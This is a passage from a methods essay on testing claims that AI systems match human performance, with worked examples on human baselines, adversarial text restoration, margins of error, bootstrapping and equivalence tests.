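Pooling answers helps models as well as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement between language models and three human coders on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing the individual coders with their majority vote raised agreement by 0.08 on average, and taking a majority vote among the models raised it by 0.07. If the human baseline is a vote among several people, it should probably be compared with a vote among several runs of the model.

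The rule for setting the human score can decide whether the machine beats it. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) took its human score from professionals doing their ordinary work, with a second person correcting the first. Their transcripts had 5.9% of words wrong. Saon and colleagues' program got 5.5% wrong, which would have beaten that score. It would also have beaten the average of their three transcribers before checking (5.7%), but not the average after checking (5.3%) or the best transcriber's 5.1%. Saon and colleagues compared the program with the best transcriber and concluded that it had not reached human performance.

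*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a less familiar rule to set its human baseline. It scores AI systems on how few actions they need in game-like environments, and it tests ten members of the public on each environment. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it and uses the result of the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. People who failed the level don't count, so if five of the ten complete it, the baseline is the third-best of ten. A restoration baseline that dropped sentences people couldn't read would be inflated in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a short justification whenever the human figure is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's.

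### Distracting sentences and the worst of five

The number of attempts an attack gets also affects the human score. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage gave the answer, John Elway, but the added sentence said that "Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

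Three crowd workers answered each question by copying text from the passage, which largely avoids typing errors. Jia and Liang took the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed, and scored its overlap with the correct words on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Passages | People | Average of 16 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| Worst of up to five added sentences | 79.5 | 36.4 |
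| One random added sentence | 89.2 | 46.6 |

Much of the 13.1-point drop for people in the second row comes from the scoring. Each passage had up to five versions, and only the worst answer counted. If the added sentences had no effect and people made random mistakes on 5% of passages, they would still make at least one mistake in five attempts about 23% of the time. With one random sentence added, people lost only 3.4 points.

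The mistakes support this explanation. When people got a question wrong after getting the original right, they had taken the answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main programs. A restoration test would have the same problem if the researcher altered each sentence five times and counted only people's worst answer.

### Splitting scores by attack and strength

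As in the BERT-Defense test, an overall average depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose people restore 90% of phonetic attacks and 20% of full shuffles, while a program restores 60% and 70%. With equal numbers of each, the program averages 65% and people average 55%. If three-quarters of the sentences are phonetic attacks, the same restoration rates give people an average of 72.5% and the program 62.5%.

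The strength of the attack can reverse a result too. Keller and colleagues ran their phonetic attack at five perturbation levels, with these results for the attack-agnostic version of BERT-Defense and the spellchecker:

| *p* | Edit distance, BERT-Defense | Edit distance, spellchecker | MoverScore, BERT-Defense | MoverScore, spellchecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.35 | 0.776 | 0.632 |
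| 0.3 | 8.77 | 8.29 | 0.569 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 11.78 | 0.437 | 0.275 |
| 0.7 | 16.37 | 14.33 | 0.350 | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 18.45 | 15.81 | 0.314 | 0.194 |

On edit distance, BERT-Defense is slightly ahead at *p* = 0.1 and behind at every higher level, a change that an average over the five levels would hide. On MoverScore, it is ahead at all five levels.

The conditions people work under can have a similar effect. In *HumanVQA*, 13 of 20 models answered questions about images more accurately than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds. Only six did better than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

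The researcher should therefore report human and machine scores for each attack at each strength, and leave unaltered sentences out of any overall average. Splitting the results leaves fewer sentences in each group, which makes each score less certain. If she also wants one overall figure, she can weight the attacks by how often they occur where the defence will be used. For example, if the defence is for a forum where users mostly swap letters for symbols, there is little reason to give full shuffles a tenth of the weight.

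## Judging and reporting a claim of human parity

Comparing scores supports a claim that a machine matches or exceeds people only if the machine and the people took the same test. There must also be enough data to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

### The same test for both sides

In a fair restoration test, people and the program work on the same altered sentences, have comparable examples and knowledge of the attacks, and are scored by the same rules. Keller and colleagues met part of this standard by scoring BERT-Defense and the crowd workers on the same 40 sentences per condition.

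Mismatches are easy to miss when the human score comes from an earlier publication. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests but no human scores. When they added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But they note that on the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one.

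The test format can change scores considerably. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version of the virology test, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. In *HumanVQA*, human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five answer options than with only two. Format would also distort the comparison in a restoration study if the program chose each word from a short list while people had to type it unaided.

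### How precise 40 sentences are

Suppose that readers exactly restore 60% of the sentences in one condition of the 2021 experiment, which had 40 sentences and four readers for each. If the 160 answers were independent, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{160}} \approx 0.076$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. But the answers are not independent, because a sentence that defeats one reader will probably defeat the next. The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar prompts, divides the number of answers by the *design effect*:

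$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per sentence and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same sentence. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 160 answers are equivalent to 64 independent ones and the margin grows to 12 points. The 0.5 is an assumption, but a researcher can estimate *ρ* from the answers.

Adding readers for the same sentences helps little. With ten readers per sentence, the 400 answers would be equivalent to 73 independent ones, and adding more readers could never raise that above 80. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a language model rates the same item repeatedly. For the most repetitive model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and the estimate for twenty was 1.123. Using more sentences is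 better. With 80 sentences and two readers each, the same 160 answers would be equivalent to 107 independent ones, giving a margin of about 9 points.

Readers also differ in skill, so answers from the same reader are correlated too. Suppose this correlation is 0.1, which means that readers' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The design effect then gains a further term, 0.1 times one less than the number of answers per reader. This matters little for a single attack, since each of the 27 workers restored only about six sentences per condition. It matters much more for the average over all nine attacks, to which each worker contributed about 53 answers:

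| What the calculation allows for | Margin for one attack (160 answers) | Margin for nine attacks (1,440 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all answers independent) | ±7.6 points | ±2.5 points |
| Shared sentences | ±12.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| Shared sentences and shared readers | ±13.1 points | ±7.0 points |

Treating every answer as independent makes the margin of error for the nine-attack average look almost three times too small. With only 27 readers, that margin would stay near 6 points however many sentences they restored.

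These margins are for the human score alone. The program's score is also uncertain, since a different set of 40 sentences might have raised or lowered it. The researcher should therefore subtract the program's result from the human result for each sentence and average the differences. Easy sentences raise both scores, so much of their effect cancels out. If the human and machine results have a correlation of 0.5 across sentences, the margin for the difference on one attack is about 15 points, compared with 20 if they are uncorrelated. Even with a 15-point margin, the test could miss that a program is 10 points worse than people on an attack.

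### Resampling and mixed models

In practice the researcher doesn't have to assume these correlations, because she can estimate the uncertainty by resampling her own data, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 40 sentences at random from the 40 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 27 readers from the 27 in the same way.
3. Keep the answers that the drawn readers gave to the drawn sentences, counting repeats, along with the program's answers to those sentences.
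4. Calculate the difference between the human and machine scores.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

Resampling should draw whole sentences and whole readers, because drawing single answers would treat them as independent again. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. *Learned but Not Read* (2026), a study of programs that predict where people look in an image, resamples its images and training runs together, 20,000 times. *HumanVQA* resampled participants and questions separately. Its largest gap between viewing conditions, 14 points, had an interval of 12.5 to 15.6 when participants were resampled and 12.4 to 15.7 when questions were. The agreement is reassuring, but each interval leaves out one source of uncertainty.

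A mixed model instead describes each answer with an equation. If *p* is the chance that an answer is correct, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + s_i + r_j$$

where *M* is 1 for the program and 0 for a person, *s*ᵢ is how easy sentence *i* is, and *r*ⱼ is the skill of reader *j* (zero for the program). The model treats the sentences and readers as samples from larger populations, and *β*₁ measures the program's advantage. The researcher has to convert this back into percentage points, since few people can interpret a difference in log-odds.

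This version assumes that a hard sentence is equally hard for people and the program, which is wrong for full shuffles and phonetic attacks. She can instead let the program's advantage vary by attack or, with enough data, by sentence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering terms for such variation whenever the same items appear in several conditions. Mixed models usually assume that answers are equally correlated within every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the result with a direct calculation that doesn't need this assumption.

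Both methods become unreliable with few sentences or readers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The 2021 experiment had only 27 readers and 40 sentences per condition, so even a careful analysis might produce intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

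### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Keller and colleagues report no significance test comparing BERT-Defense with people. They did compare the edit distances of 20 native and seven non-native English speakers and found no significant difference (*p* = .85), but with groups this small, that result is weak evidence that the two groups perform equally well.

That p-value means that if the two groups were really equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 85% of the time. It does not mean that there is an 85% chance they are equal. With groups this small, the standard error of the difference is

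$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{7}} \approx 0.44$$

standard deviations, if both groups vary equally. The 95% interval therefore extends about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the observed gap, which must have been close to zero. If readers' average edit distances had a standard deviation of three characters, either group could really be worse by about two and a half characters per sentence. BERT-Defense's attack-specific version left about that many errors on several attacks, so this would be a large difference. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

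A researcher who wanted to find no difference could test fewer people. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy almost unchanged, guards against this in its registered plan: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

### Testing for equivalence

To show parity, the researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. She then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the machine is worse than people by at least Δ, and that it is better by at least Δ. If she can reject both at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within that margin. The usual shortcut is to check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.)

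For example, in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the output of two audio systems on a five-point scale, and the researchers chose a margin of 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. One system was probably slightly better, but by less than the researchers considered important.

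For a restoration test with a margin of 5 points, the possible results include:

| 90% interval for machine minus people | What it supports |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | The machine matches people |
| +1 to +4 points | The machine is slightly ahead, but too little to matter |
| −3 to +9 points | The machine is not worse by 5 points and may be better |
| +6 to +12 points | The machine is better by an amount that matters |
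| −9 to +7 points | Nothing yet, although there is "no significant difference" |

A wide margin makes parity easy to show. With a margin of 20 points, a program that restored 55% of sentences could "match" people who restored 70%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends setting the threshold for practical importance before the analysis. For a forum that receives 1,000 disguised insults a day, a difference of 5 points is 50 insults, and the moderators can judge whether that matters. Researchers can also report results at several margins to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports results at 3 and 7 points alongside its main margin of 5.

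*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a near miss honestly. It compared AI systems on 635 rules with a margin of 5 points set in advance. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin but to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the researchers called the second result "near-parity" and not a match. They also warn that they ran each system only once, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. A restoration test of a language model should therefore include several runs.

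The BERT-Defense experiment was too small to show parity within 5 points. On the assumptions above, the 90% interval for the difference over all nine attacks would extend about 6 points each way, so it would not fit within the 5-point margin even if people and the program had identical scores. With 63 readers sharing the same work, the interval would just fit, but only if the observed difference were almost zero.

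Testing each attack separately also makes false positives more likely. If a program equals people on nine attacks, nine independent significance tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of finding at least one difference. A claim that the program beats people on *some* attack therefore has to be corrected for the number of tests. *evalci* does this across every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out. A claim that the program matches people on *every* attack needs no such correction, but the program has to pass the equivalence test on all nine.

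### What published studies leave out

Readers can rarely check any of this from a published human baseline. In the *HumanVQA* audit of November 2026, 49 of 101 reports gave a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit, and 28 did not give the number of participants. The researchers emphasise that the original tests may still have been careful, since the audit measures only what the reports disclose.

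A score is hard to reproduce when its report leaves out details of the test. On V\*, a benchmark that involves finding small objects in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Participants in *HumanVQA* reached only 60.6% under the most favourable of four conditions. The two tests used different selections of questions and different answer formats, and the fixed image sizes in *HumanVQA* may have made small details invisible.

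Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. The share of papers that reported each item was:

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of samples evaluated | 85% |
| Number of people | 77% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
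| Sample size based on a power calculation | 0% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 items on Mei and colleagues' list, and none reported all 20. These figures are generous, because a paper got credit for any mention of an item, and approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on yes-or-no items. They may not apply to human baselines, since Mei and colleagues studied people as judges of machine output, not as competitors. But both kinds of study need to report the same basic facts about the people and the analysis.

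### What disclosure standards ask for

Two recent standards would fill many of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has separate requirements for minimum and full credit. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for AI tests of any kind, based on a review of 52 papers, including STREAM. Developers don't have to complete every field.

| Topic | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | *Evaluation Cards* |
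|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Number and qualifications; recruitment and likely sampling bias for full credit | Which people served as the reference |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources; typical time spent for full credit | The conditions, and how the researchers made them comparable with the model's |
| Pay | How the researchers motivated people, for full credit | Compensation, as one of the protections for participants |
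| Ethics | Not among its human-baseline criteria | Ethics approval, consent and privacy |
| Human score | Summary statistics; uncertainty and reasons for the choice of statistic for full credit | Uncertainty, and how to interpret scores above the human level |
| Sample size | Number of people; recommends a power calculation but doesn't require one | A power calculation or another justification, and the smallest detectable difference |
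| Related answers | Not among its human-baseline criteria | Assumptions about independence and clustering |
| No human baseline | An explanation and another point of comparison | No specific item |

STREAM is more useful than *Evaluation Cards* for judging whether people had a fair chance to do well. For example, STREAM covers pay as a source of motivation, whereas *Evaluation Cards* covers it as part of protecting participants. *Evaluation Cards* covers whether the statistics support the conclusion more thoroughly. A restoration study should follow both, and neither takes much space.

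The most useful addition would be a file with one row per answer, giving the sentence, an anonymous code for the reader, the altered text, the restoration and the time taken. With this file and the program's output, anyone could apply a different scoring rule, resample the sentences and readers, or test a different margin.

### A checklist for readers

| Question to ask about the claim | Error it catches |
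|---|---|
| Did people and the machine get the same sentences, comparable examples and the same information about the attacks? | Mistaking better preparation for better reading |
| Did the same scoring rule apply to both, and is the human score an average, a vote or the best individual? | Letting the scoring rule decide the winner |
| Who were the readers, what were they paid, and how did the researchers check for carelessness and chatbot use? | A human score that is too low because people rushed, or too high because a chatbot answered |
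| How many people dropped out or were excluded, and why? | A baseline that describes only the people who remained |
| How many different sentences and readers were there, not just how many answers? | Treating 160 related answers as 160 independent ones |
| Does the interval for the difference allow for both sentences and readers? | Mistaking a lucky choice of sentences or people for a real result |
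| Did the researchers set a margin in advance, and does the interval fit inside it? | Reading "no significant difference" as parity |
| Are there separate results for each attack and strength? | An average that depends on a favourable mix of attacks |
| Does the headline describe the version of the program that achieved the result? | Crediting a general defence with the score of one built for the test |
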